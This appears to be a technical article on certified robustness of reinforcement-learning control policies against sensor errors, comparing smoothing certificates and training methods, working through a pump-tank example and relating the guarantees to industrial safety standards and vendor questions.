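The large Freeway radii may come from policies that largely ignore their observations. At σ = 4.0, the noise on each pixel is four times the full range from black to white, yet the robustly trained policies scored as well as before. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and a policy that always walks forward scores points whatever it observes, so its certified radius is unlimited. Similarly, when the tank has a steady inflow of 50 m³/h, running the 200 m³/h pump at every fourth decision keeps the level constant without any sensors. Before crediting a policy with robustness, an engineer should therefore check how much return a fixed schedule of actions would earn under the same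 disturbances.

Radii also vary within a run. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius follows the same cycle in every round. It is small while the ball moves towards the opponent, grows once the opponent returns it, and rises quickly as the ball approaches the policy's paddle. When the opponent misses and the ball leaves the screen, the radius drops sharply. The smallest radii thus mostly occur when the action hardly matters.

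That pattern does not hold for every plant. The two-unit pump network has small radii around 4.95 m, where a wrong command does no harm, and around 6.1 m, where one can start the rise that ends in an overflow. An engineer has to find out, for each cluster of small radii, what happens after the wrong action.

### CartPole in degrees and metres

Wu and colleagues did not rescale CartPole's four readings, so a radius of 0.1 can mean 0.1 m, 0.1 m/s, 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) or 0.1 radians per second. They also left Highway's readings as the simulator supplied them, but the simulator's usual settings already scale positions and speeds, so a radius there is not in metres.

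Kumar and colleagues tested CartPole with noise of up to 0.8, and Wang and colleagues with noise of 0.2 to 1.0. Both describe the inputs as the four physical quantities. Assuming these are unscaled, noise of 0.2 is 11.5 degrees on the pole angle, close to the 12-degree tilt that ends a run. A policy that sees five successive readings can average them and reduce the noise to about 5 degrees, if the pole has barely moved between readings.

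A run budget of 0.2 over 200 decisions covers a constant error of 0.81 degrees if only the angle is wrong. If all four readings are wrong together, it covers 7 mm in position, 7 mm/s in speed, 0.41 degrees in angle and 0.41 degrees per second in rate of turn.

A sensor that divides a full turn into 1,000 steps measures the angle to within 0.18 degrees, well inside that budget. The rate of turn is harder to measure accurately. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and if it calculates the rate from two successive angles, rounding alone can make the rate wrong by 0.36/0.02 = 18 degrees per second, or 0.31 radians per second. One such error exceeds the budget for the entire run. The engineer would need a sensor about 30 times finer, a rate averaged over more readings, or a certificate with more noise on that input.

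### Certified returns

Training can improve a certified return only by making the policy fail less often under noise. The amount of noise and the number of test runs set an upper limit that no training can exceed. If a CartPole policy never drops the pole in 10,000 runs, the step-by-step method of Kumar and colleagues can certify at most this share of the maximum return:

| Noise σ | Noise on the pole angle | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.6 | Budget 1.0 |
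|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5° | 98% | 56% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 22.9° | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 57.3° | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% |

Real policies fall short of these limits because they drop the pole in some runs, and they drop it more often as the noise grows.

Kumar and colleagues compared each guarantee with the score of an undefended policy under attack. They ran their budget-saving attack with several thresholds and used the most harmful threshold at each budget. On CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than the undefended policy's score.

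This is strong evidence for smoothing on those two tasks, because a better attack on the undefended policy could only widen the difference. The paper does not claim such a result on the other two tasks, Freeway and a hill-climbing car with a continuous command. Smoothing may still have worked there, since a loose bound could also explain the lack of a result.

The size of the advantage also depends on the undefended policy. On CartPole, the policy that reads five observations at once was much easier to attack than the one that reads only the latest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that having 20 inputs instead of four makes the network more complex and so more vulnerable. At large budgets, the guarantee exceeded the undefended score in both versions.

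Certified budgets for video games are still physically very small. In one-round Pong, Wang and colleagues report the clearest gains from their training method at run budgets between 0.04 and 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A round takes about 100 decisions, so a budget of 0.25 spread over the whole round allows an error of less than a tenth of a grey level on each pixel. The same budget would cover a real camera's rounding errors for about seven frames.

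### A loose bound or a weak attack

Smoothed policies usually score much better under attack than their certificates guarantee, possibly because the known attacks on them have clear weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues choose each perturbation by averaging the Q-values over 128 random draws of noise. The policy acts on a single draw, so a perturbation that makes the wrong action look best on average may fail on that draw. Wang and colleagues point out that their own attacks start using the perturbation budget at the first decision instead of saving it for the decisions where it would reduce reward the most. On the Ant robot, a learned attack did far more damage than any earlier one, which is another reason to doubt that known attacks show the worst case.

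The tree search of Wu and colleagues often certifies a lower bound on return that equals the return under attack. On Highway, though, a clear gap remained for two of the nine methods at large σ, and they say a better attack or a tighter bound might close it. They also found policies that scored the same under attack but had very different certificates, and they take this as a reason to certify. This does support certifying policies, but the policy with the lower certificate may be just as robust and only harder to prove robust.

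For an ordinary tank, most of the gap comes from the bound. With a budget of 0.212 for an hour and σ = 0.2, an attacker who spreads the budget evenly can change the probability of each command by about 2.2 percentage points. Over 360 decisions, that is about eight wrong commands. Each shifts the level by 20 mm, so together they shift it by 0.16 m if the policy never corrects them. A level near the middle of a 1 m band would stay inside it. The certificate still allows the share of bad hours to rise from 1% to 10%, because it must also cover the worst possible plant.

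This estimate assumes average behaviour and a favourable starting level, so it is not a proof. Working backwards through a plant model would show exactly how much of the gap is due to the bound.

### Training on noisy or attacked readings

The simplest way to prepare a policy for smoothing is to train it with the same noise. Kumar and colleagues do this for every policy, and Wang and colleagues advise matching the noise levels in training and smoothing because a mismatch lowers the reward when the policy is used.

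Wu and colleagues trained a policy with noise of only 0.005, chosen because it worked best under attack, then certified it on Freeway with noise of up to 1.0. The policy did hardly better than an ordinary one. Its certified radius stayed small, and its best σ was about 0.1. The result shows that training with slight noise doesn't prepare a policy for heavy noise, but it leaves open how well training at the matching level would have worked.

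Adversarial training replaces random noise with perturbations from a simulated attack. Wu and colleagues attacked only half of the training frames to keep training stable. On Freeway, the resulting policy's certified radius also stayed small as σ grew.

Regularisation leaves the readings alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. Three methods illustrate the options:

- **SA-MDP**, by Zhang and colleagues, adds a penalty when some permitted perturbation could bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the preferred action. One version looks for that perturbation by gradient search, which can miss the worst one. The other uses a convex relaxation, which cannot miss it but may exaggerate its effect.
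- **RADIAL**, by Oikarinen and colleagues, calculates an upper bound on the training loss over all permitted perturbations and minimises that bound. In the version that Wu's group tested, the permitted error grows during training from zero to one grey level per pixel.
- **WocaR**, by Liang, Sun and colleagues, estimates the lowest return that a bounded attacker could cause and trains the policy to raise it along with the ordinary return. It does so without training a separate attacker.

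No method was best in every environment. Wu and colleagues found the largest action radii with RADIAL on Freeway for σ up to 1.0, and with the convex version of SA-MDP on Pong. On CartPole, the cautious controller CARRL became the best method as σ increased, although it changes only how the policy chooses actions, not how the network learns. On Highway, CARRL did best at low noise, and RADIAL had the best certified returns at high noise.

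How good a training method looks also depends on the kind of certificate. Training against simulated attacks produced no certified actions in the interval tests on Atari games. But under smoothing, the gradient-search version of SA-MDP, which also uses simulated attacks, gained the most on Freeway as σ rose towards 4.0.

A network intended for interval bounds should have those bounds in its training loss. For a classifier, the usual form is

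loss = κ × (loss on the true input) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the interval bound)

Training starts with κ near 1 and a very small permitted error, then gradually lowers κ and increases the error. On the two-unit pump network, the margin at the reading is 0.21 and its interval bound is −0.01. Ordinary training does not optimize that bound. The second term would push it above zero, for example by shrinking the weight of 5 that magnifies the uncertainty in h₁.

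### Widening the gap between the two best actions

Wang and colleagues designed CAMP for smoothing certificates. It starts from the formula for the action radius, which grows with the gap between the two highest average Q-values. On the tank, averages of 0.60 and 0.55 gave a radius of 0.0128 with σ = 0.2. If training moved these averages to 0.65 and 0.50, the radius would triple to 0.0385.

The method adds a penalty of max(0, η − gap), multiplied by a weight λ. The target η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current training batch, so the gap is below the target for nearly every decision.

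Wang and colleagues found that they could not simply add this penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss, because the network then overestimated its Q-values. A likely reason is that Q-learning takes the best value in the next state as part of its target, so pushing up the best value also raises the targets for earlier states. CAMP avoids this with two networks:

1. A reference network learns the Q-values in the ordinary way, on noisy readings.
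2. A primary network learns to prefer the same actions as the reference network, without having to match its Q-values.
3. The gap penalty applies only to the primary network, and only where the reference network agrees about which of the two actions is better.
4. After training, the primary network plays 10,000 new runs, and Kumar's formula turns their returns into a certificate.

The penalty is approximate because it treats a longer run as a series of single decisions and assumes that the reference network ranks the actions correctly. The certificate doesn't depend on either assumption, so if one is wrong, training can produce a poor policy, but the guarantee remains valid.

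CAMP raised the certified return on every task tested. The largest gain was on CartPole with five observations and σ = 0.4, where the certified return doubled for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Gains were also large on Highway but smaller on the three Atari games. On CartPole, varying λ between 0.5 and 16 made little difference, except that small values did worse with heavy noise and large values did worse with light noise.

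| Task | Training, baseline (GPU hours) | Training, CAMP (GPU hours) | Score, both trained without noise: baseline | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, one observation | 0.47 | 0.98 | 199.94 | 200.00 |
| CartPole, five observations | 0.42 | 0.93 | 199.50 | 195.81 |
| Highway | 7.00 | 13.78 | – | – |
| Pong, one round | 12.73 | 27.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Freeway | 14.60 | 29.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bank Heist | 19.63 | 20.11 | – | – |

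Training takes about twice as long on five of the six tasks. For a small controller that is an extra half hour, a small burden compared with doubling the noise or buying better sensors. When there is no noise, the gap penalty by itself barely lowers the score, except on CartPole with five observations, where the score drops by about four points.

A user may see a gain larger or smaller than the factor of two. Wang and colleagues note that their baseline gives different results from Kumar and colleagues' baseline, even though both train with Gaussian noise. They suspect that differences in software libraries and pixel scaling are the cause. They also warn that this kind of training can be highly unstable and that the quality of a policy may vary with the graphics processor. The certificate is unaffected because it applies to one particular trained network.

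#### The weakest decision

Wang and colleagues also recorded the smallest gap between the top two Q-values in 10,000 CartPole runs. For the baselines, it was zero at every noise level. For CAMP, it was zero in three settings and largest at σ = 0.8, where it reached 2.02 × 10⁻⁴. They conclude that CAMP widens the smallest gap and so makes the policy more robust.

The improvement is physically negligible. If the Q-values span a range of 1, a gap of 2 × 10⁻⁴ near the middle of that range gives a certified radius of 0.0002, or about a hundredth of a degree of pole angle. A wider range would make the radius smaller.

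A near-zero minimum is also expected. Ten thousand runs contain up to two million decisions, and some will fall very close to the point where the policy switches from one action to the other. If the Q-values change continuously, the gap between the two actions' Q-values is zero at that point.

Rounding may explain part of the difference between CAMP and the baselines. Several of CAMP's smallest gaps are whole multiples of 1.86 × 10⁻⁹, the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers around 0.02. An ordinary Q-network for CartPole estimates returns of up to about 87. Above 64, the spacing is 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, so any smaller difference is rounded to either zero or a full step. Two actions can therefore be equally close to tied in both networks but show a gap of 10⁻⁹ in one and zero in the other.

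Proving that every action stays the same is therefore unlikely to certify a long run, because the decision with the smallest radius limits the proof. CAMP's benefit appears in the certified return, which can tolerate some changed actions. The certified ratio of Wu and colleagues, the share of decisions whose radius is at least a chosen size, is a better measure for comparing policies decision by decision. For the tank, that size would be the sensor error of 0.0112.

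### The price in normal performance

Adding noise lowers reward even when the sensors are perfect and nobody attacks. In Freeway with ε = 0.001, Wu and colleagues certified at least 3 points over 200 decisions for the convex SA-MDP policy at σ = 0.005, but only 1 point at large values of σ. At ε = 1.2, where small values of σ give no guarantee, RADIAL's certified minimum was 2 points at σ = 0.75 and 1 point at σ = 1.0. The best choice is therefore the smallest σ that covers the sensor error, since any further noise lowers the certified minimum.

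In 2024, Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents earned low rewards even without an attack and were not very robust under attack. To address this, they developed S-DQN for discrete actions and S-PPO, which trains smoothed policies for continuous actions. S-DQN places a second network before the Q-network to remove noise from the observation. The certificate remains valid with this denoiser because the proof treats everything after the added noise as one network.

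Denoising works well on images because many pixels carry the same information. Averaging the 25 pixels of a bright object, for example, cuts the noise to a fifth. The tank has only one level reading. Suppose the level usually stays within about 0.3 m of 5 m and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 m. The best estimate from a single noisy reading gives that reading a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 2²), or about 2%, and relies on the usual level for the rest. If the water rises by half a metre, the estimate rises by only about 1 cm, so denoising removes most of the signal along with the noise. Only more sensors or a memory of earlier readings can help.

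#### Training to avoid risk

Risk-averse training can improve a certificate because Kumar's formula magnifies rare failures. Consider three policies for an hour on the tank, with a budget of 0.212 and σ = 0.2:

| Returns without attack | Mean | Certified mean |
|---|---|---|
| 360 in 97.2% of runs, otherwise 0 | 350 | 289 |
| 350 in every run | 350 | 350 |
| 280 in every run | 280 | 280 |

The first two policies have the same mean, but the steady one has a much higher floor. The third is just as steady, but so cautious that it ends up below the erratic policy.

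Li and colleagues trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion for CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine replacement problem. They report the same rise and fall in separate certifications of average return and a risk-averse utility. Risk aversion helped most at larger budgets. Operators therefore have to try several degrees of risk aversion to find the right one, even if they care only about the average.

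The advantage at large budgets may have little practical value. The lunar lander tests use noise of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. If 0.05 is also the standard deviation of the smoothing noise, a budget of 0.25 is five standard deviations. An outcome that occurs in 99.9% of unattacked runs would then have a guaranteed probability of only 3% under attack, so the guaranteed returns being compared are close to the lowest possible return.

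#### Comparing methods fairly

Interval-based training has the same conflict between normal and certified performance, which researchers have studied most closely in image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues object that most papers tune each method to a single compromise and compare only those. They instead ran an automated search over all of each method's settings, including the weight κ, the training schedule and the size of the training error. The search produced a Pareto front for each method, which is the set of settings where normal accuracy cannot rise without certified accuracy falling.

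Most methods beat their own published results with different settings, so earlier studies had often tuned them poorly. Recent progress was smaller than the papers claimed, particularly for large perturbations. No method was best across the whole range. SABR did best when normal accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

These findings concern classifiers, but the reinforcement-learning comparisons share some of the weaknesses. Wu and colleagues certified a noise-trained policy that used the same training noise level for every value of σ, which makes the more elaborate methods look better than they might against a well-tuned baseline. A fair test would tune every method with equal effort and plot its certified return against its unattacked return.

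For the tank, an engineer could train 20 policies with different noise levels, gap weights and degrees of risk aversion, discard those with an unattacked mean below 355, and keep the one with the highest floor. Because the highest of 20 floors is partly due to luck, the engineer would then need to either compute the final certificate from new runs or divide the permitted error rate by 20. Dividing the error rate widens the DKW margin for 10,000 runs from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

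## What a certificate promises a plant operator

Suppose a vendor supplies the pump policy with this certificate, whose figures come from the one-hour tank example:

With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 on every reading, the policy's mean return over 360 decisions is at least 340 out of 360 for every sequence of sensor errors with a total l2 size of up to 0.212. This bound holds with 95% confidence, based on 10,000 simulated runs.

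The operator can rely on this floor only while certain conditions hold, and several of them are easy to break by accident.

### Reading the certificate clause by clause

"With Gaussian noise" means that the guarantee covers only the policy run with that noise. If an operator turns the noise off to make the pump run more smoothly, the controller is no longer certified. Changing the network's weights or the scaling of the readings also invalidates the certificate.

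The noise also has to be unpredictable. The proof by Kumar and colleagues allows the attacker to know every earlier noise draw but not the current one. Many programs start their random-number generator from a fixed seed so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. An intruder who knew the seed could calculate the next draw and choose a false reading to match, and the guarantee would fail. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed prevents this. The controller can safely log each draw after using it, and should, so that engineers can reconstruct why the pump started.

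The theorem holds for any plant, so a certificate computed from simulated runs also applies to the real plant if the distribution of returns is the same in both when the added noise is the only error in the readings. In the example, 99% of simulated hours with only this noise were good (a return of at least 350), which guaranteed that about 90% would be good under sensor errors. If a blocked pump, which the simulator leaves out, spoils one more hour in 100 on the real plant, the guaranteed share falls to 84%.

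The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (text available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It calls for validating the simulator and comparing it with physical tests, which can reveal effects that are hard to simulate, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop. It also treats incident records from operation as continuing evidence. For the tank, 1,000 hours of operation should include about ten bad hours. Twenty would suggest that the simulator is too optimistic or that sensor errors are causing harm.

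The mean depends on the starting states, but the certificate does not specify them. If one simulated run in 100 starts with a high water level, a policy that always fails from that level can still succeed in 99% of runs. On a plant where the level is always high after maintenance, that policy would fail every time it was started after maintenance. The vendor should state the range of starting levels, and an interlock with its own sensor should prevent the policy from taking control when the level is outside that range.

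"Every sequence of sensor errors" includes errors chosen by an adaptive attacker, as long as they stay within the budget. A frozen gauge, a missed calibration or a tampered reading can exceed the budget. The budget also doesn't cover a false command sent directly to the pump.

At one decision every 10 seconds, 360 decisions cover one hour. The guarantee weakens over successive hours and almost disappears over a full day. If an operator shortens the interval to 5 seconds for better control, the number of readings per hour doubles, which lowers the guaranteed share of good hours from 90% to 80% unless the policy also performs better.

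"Mean return" allows some very bad hours. A mean of 340 out of 360 is possible even if 5.6% of hours score zero.

"95% confidence" refers to one test of one finished policy, not to the best result among several candidates.

### Certifying that the tank does not overflow

The reward is based on the number of minutes the water level spends in the safe band, so an overflow reduces it only slightly. At the maximum inflow of 100 m³/h, the level takes 76 minutes to rise from the top of the band at 5.5 m to the rim at 10 m. Pumping the water back down takes another 50 minutes if the inflow has returned to 50 m³/h. A policy can therefore still get 91% of the maximum reward on a day with an overflow. If it overflows once a month and is otherwise perfect, it averages 99.7%.

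A vendor can instead certify the overflow directly, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers any yes/no outcome of a run, not just its return. If a failure has probability q without sensor errors, then under any permitted errors its probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ)

To guarantee a 0.99 probability of no overflow in an hour at B = 0.212 and σ = 0.2, the policy must avoid overflow in 99.965% of hours without sensor errors. Proving that at 95% confidence takes about 8,500 simulated hours without an overflow. The last column below assumes that each simulated hour takes 0.2 seconds on one graphics card, about as long as a CartPole run took.

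| Guaranteed limit on failures | Permitted rate without sensor errors | Failure-free simulated hours | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 3.5 in 10,000 hours | 8,500 | 28 minutes |
| 1 in 8,760 hours (one year) | 1 in a million hours | 2.9 million | 1 week |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 5 in 100 million hours | 60 million | 4.6 months |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 in a billion hours | 1 billion | 6 years |

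The simulator is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since a vendor can spread the runs over many machines. A rate of 5 failures in 100 million hours is one failure in about 2,300 years, and no plant has inflow records that long. Failures that rare will probably come from floods, power cuts and blocked pipes, so the result depends on how often the simulator produces these events.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 1 of 10,000 hours has less than a third of the failure rate allowed in the first row, but it has only a 43% chance of running for 8,500 hours without a failure. In 100,000 hours it would fail about ten times, and ten failures would still establish a rate below 1.7 in 10,000 hours at 95% confidence. The vendor has to fix the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good invalidates the confidence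 level.

A certificate's usefulness also depends on the event it covers. The water can rise at most 3.6 m in an hour, so a run that starts below 6.4 m cannot overflow within the hour even if the pump never starts. For those starting levels, a guarantee of "no overflow in an hour" is useless because it holds for every policy. A better event to certify is "the level stays below 6.4 m", because the tank then cannot overflow during that hour or the next. The table applies unchanged, since the formula depends only on the event's probability.

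The same runs can provide guarantees about other events, such as the pump running dry or starting more than ten times an hour. If all the guarantees must hold at once, the simplest method is to count a run as failed when any of these events occurs.

### What the noise does to the pump

At σ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the noise on the level is twice the width of the safe band. A policy that acts on one such reading has little information about the level, and its commands are close to random.

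At an inflow of 50 m³/h, the pump has to run a quarter of the time. If each decision had an independent 25% chance of running the pump, it would start about 68 times an hour, while large motors commonly tolerate only a few starts an hour. The return doesn't include wear from frequent starts, so a policy with an excellent certificate can still ruin the pump.

The form of randomized smoothing that TR 5469 describes averages over many noisy copies of each reading. This would make the commands steadier, but every copy contains the same sensor error, so averaging 100 copies multiplies the budget in the return formula by √100 = 10 and leaves no useful guarantee.

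A policy controlling a tank works much better when it makes decisions less often. If the controller gives it one reading every five minutes and holds each command until the next, the policy receives 12 readings an hour instead of 360, and the budget that covers the sensors falls from 0.212 to 0.039. The pump can start at most six times an hour.

| With σ = 0.2 | Decision every 10 seconds | Decision every 5 minutes |
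|---|---|---|
| Run budget for one hour | 0.212 | 0.039 |
| Failure-free hours to guarantee 1 in 100 | 8,500 | 510 |
| Failure-free hours to guarantee 1 in 100,000 | 60 million | 725,000 |

Alternatively, the vendor can keep the original guarantee and reduce the noise added to the level from 2 m to 0.37 m. The controller can also average the 30 raw readings from each five-minute period before adding the noise. Averaging cancels most of the random sensor error, and the budget stays the same because the average is never further from the true value than the worst of the 30 readings.

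The drawback is slower control. In five minutes the level can rise by 0.3 m or fall by 0.6 m, so the vendor has to check that the policy still keeps the level within a 1 m band. This option can work for tanks, buildings and other slow plants, but not for systems like CartPole, where the pole can fall in well under a second.

### How the numbers compare with safety standards

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. For functions that operate more than once a year, the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists SIL 1 as between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 100,000. SIL 2 is ten times stricter. The UK safety regulator HSE accepts no claim of a failure rate below one in a billion hours.

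A guarantee of 99% per hour allows 1,000 times as many failures as the upper limit of SIL 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy, because the guarantee assumes the worst possible sensor errors in every hour, while a SIL rate describes expected operation. However, meeting the rate would not be enough, because IEC 61508 also requires evidence that the developers avoided systematic design mistakes, which simulated runs do not provide.

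An ordinary controller doesn't need a SIL if a separate system provides the safety. A 2025 support article by the controls manufacturer Omron summarizes the conditions in IEC 61508:

- The plant's safety analysis must assume that the controller fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours.
- Someone must demonstrate that the controller achieves the assumed rate.
- The analysis must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures.
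- The controller must be separate from the safety system.

IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, sets a similar floor. The consultancy Kenexis calls the sentence that sets it probably the most argued-over in the standard, because claiming a lower rate makes an ordinary controller a SIL 1 device. The last row of the first table is therefore pointless for the pump policy, since even after a billion perfect simulated hours, an operator could not assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours unless the vendor had developed the whole controller as a safety system.

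#### A certificate and a float switch

A tank would usually have a float switch at 6.4 m that starts the pump whatever the policy does. The certificate then limits how often the switch has to act. As HSE points out, a control system that fails more often makes more demands on the safety system and so raises the overall probability of failure.

Under the worst permitted errors, a guarantee of 99% per hour allows up to 88 demands on the switch a year, assuming every hour starts within the certified range of levels. The guarantee in the second row of the first table reduces this to one a year. SIL 1 devices for such rare demands fail on between 1 and 10 of every 100 demands. A switch at the better end of that range would fail when needed about once in 100 years, or roughly once in a million hours. The policy and switch together reach this figure with 2.9 million simulated hours, while the policy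 alone would need a billion. An operator would also have an hour after the failure to start the pump by hand.

The switch must not use the policy's level gauge. If it did, one faulty gauge could give both the switch and the policy a wrong reading. Sharing the gauge would also invalidate the certificate, because the theorem assumes that sensor errors reach the plant only through readings with noise added. Any backup rule, alarm or interlock that acts on the raw gauge reading gives the error a second path to the plant.

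TR 5469 supports this division of work. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. The pump policy with a float switch belongs to the second group. Even for this group, the report identifies no sufficient methods when nobody can establish the AI's required properties. It does describe additional ways to check some neural networks that fall short of existing standards, and a robustness certificate could be one of them. It notes that formal proofs that a network's outputs stay unchanged are still difficult to scale to large networks.

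The report also assumes that training ends before the system goes into use, unless the AI has no influence on safety. A policy that keeps learning on the plant would also lose its certificate.

TR 5469 contains no requirements, and some older safety standards explicitly forbid AI. A successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The German standards institute DIN says the first part of TS 22440 is meant to be used with existing safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The third part gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on April 11, 2026.

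### Official guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), does not discuss robustness certificates, but several of its recommendations affect how an operator should use one.

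The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Nobody can approve 8,640 pump commands a day, but a person can decide what happens when the level leaves its normal range. They also recommend thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. On the tank, the float switch could hand control to a simple on/off rule and call an operator. The certificate covers the combined system if the vendor includes this fallback in the simulated runs, but the vendor has to repeat the runs if the plant adds it later.

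CISA and its partners also advise testing on separate equipment first, then on realistic hardware, and finally in production. This order suits a certified policy because the hardware tests can expose a wrong scaling factor or a missing noise generator. Either error would invalidate the proof without causing a visible fault.

Plant operators first ask of any project whether an established technology already meets the need. For this tank, two float switches and a relay would keep the level in the band. A learned policy has to offer something more, such as lower electricity costs, and the vendor should show that the benefit remains with the added noise.

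### Evidence beyond games

The return certificates in this field come mostly from video games and small simulated control tasks. Kumar and colleagues named control problems in real environments as future work. Li and colleagues study a machine replacement problem, which is closer to industrial use, but it concerns when to replace equipment, not how to run it from second to second. These results show that the calculations work, but they are little evidence that a policy can control a particular plant with a given amount of sensor noise. A vendor has to demonstrate that separately.

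### Questions for a vendor

1. **Which event does the certificate rule out, and with what probability per hour?** A mean return alone is not a safety claim.
2. **What are σ, the norm, the error budget, the run length and the decision interval in physical units?** The vendor should also supply the scaling constants.
3. **Does the delivered controller add the same noise as in the test?** Ask how it generates the noise and who can turn it off.
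4. **How often does the pump start in a normal hour with the noise on?** Compare the answer with the motor's limit.
5. **From which starting levels did the simulated runs begin?** Ask what prevents the policy from taking control outside that range.
6. **Which equipment faults and inflow patterns does the simulator include, and how often do they occur?** The vendor should be able to show a comparison with records from the plant.
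7. **How many policies did the vendor test, and did the final certificate use new runs?** The vendor should have fixed the number of runs beforehand.
8. **Does any other part of the controller act on the raw sensor readings?** If so, the theorem behind the certificate does not apply.
9. **How would a float switch or a fixed pumping schedule score in the same test?** If the scores are similar, the plant may not need a learned policy.
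10. **What happens after a software update?** A new network needs a new certificate, and the contract should give the operator control over when to install it.
11. **Can the operator disable the AI, and does the controller work without an internet connection?** CISA and its partners recommend asking for both, and for a duty to disclose any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action.
12. **Has this controller run on a similar plant, with the noise on?** Ask for the number of hours and the number of failures, including those that a backup system caught.
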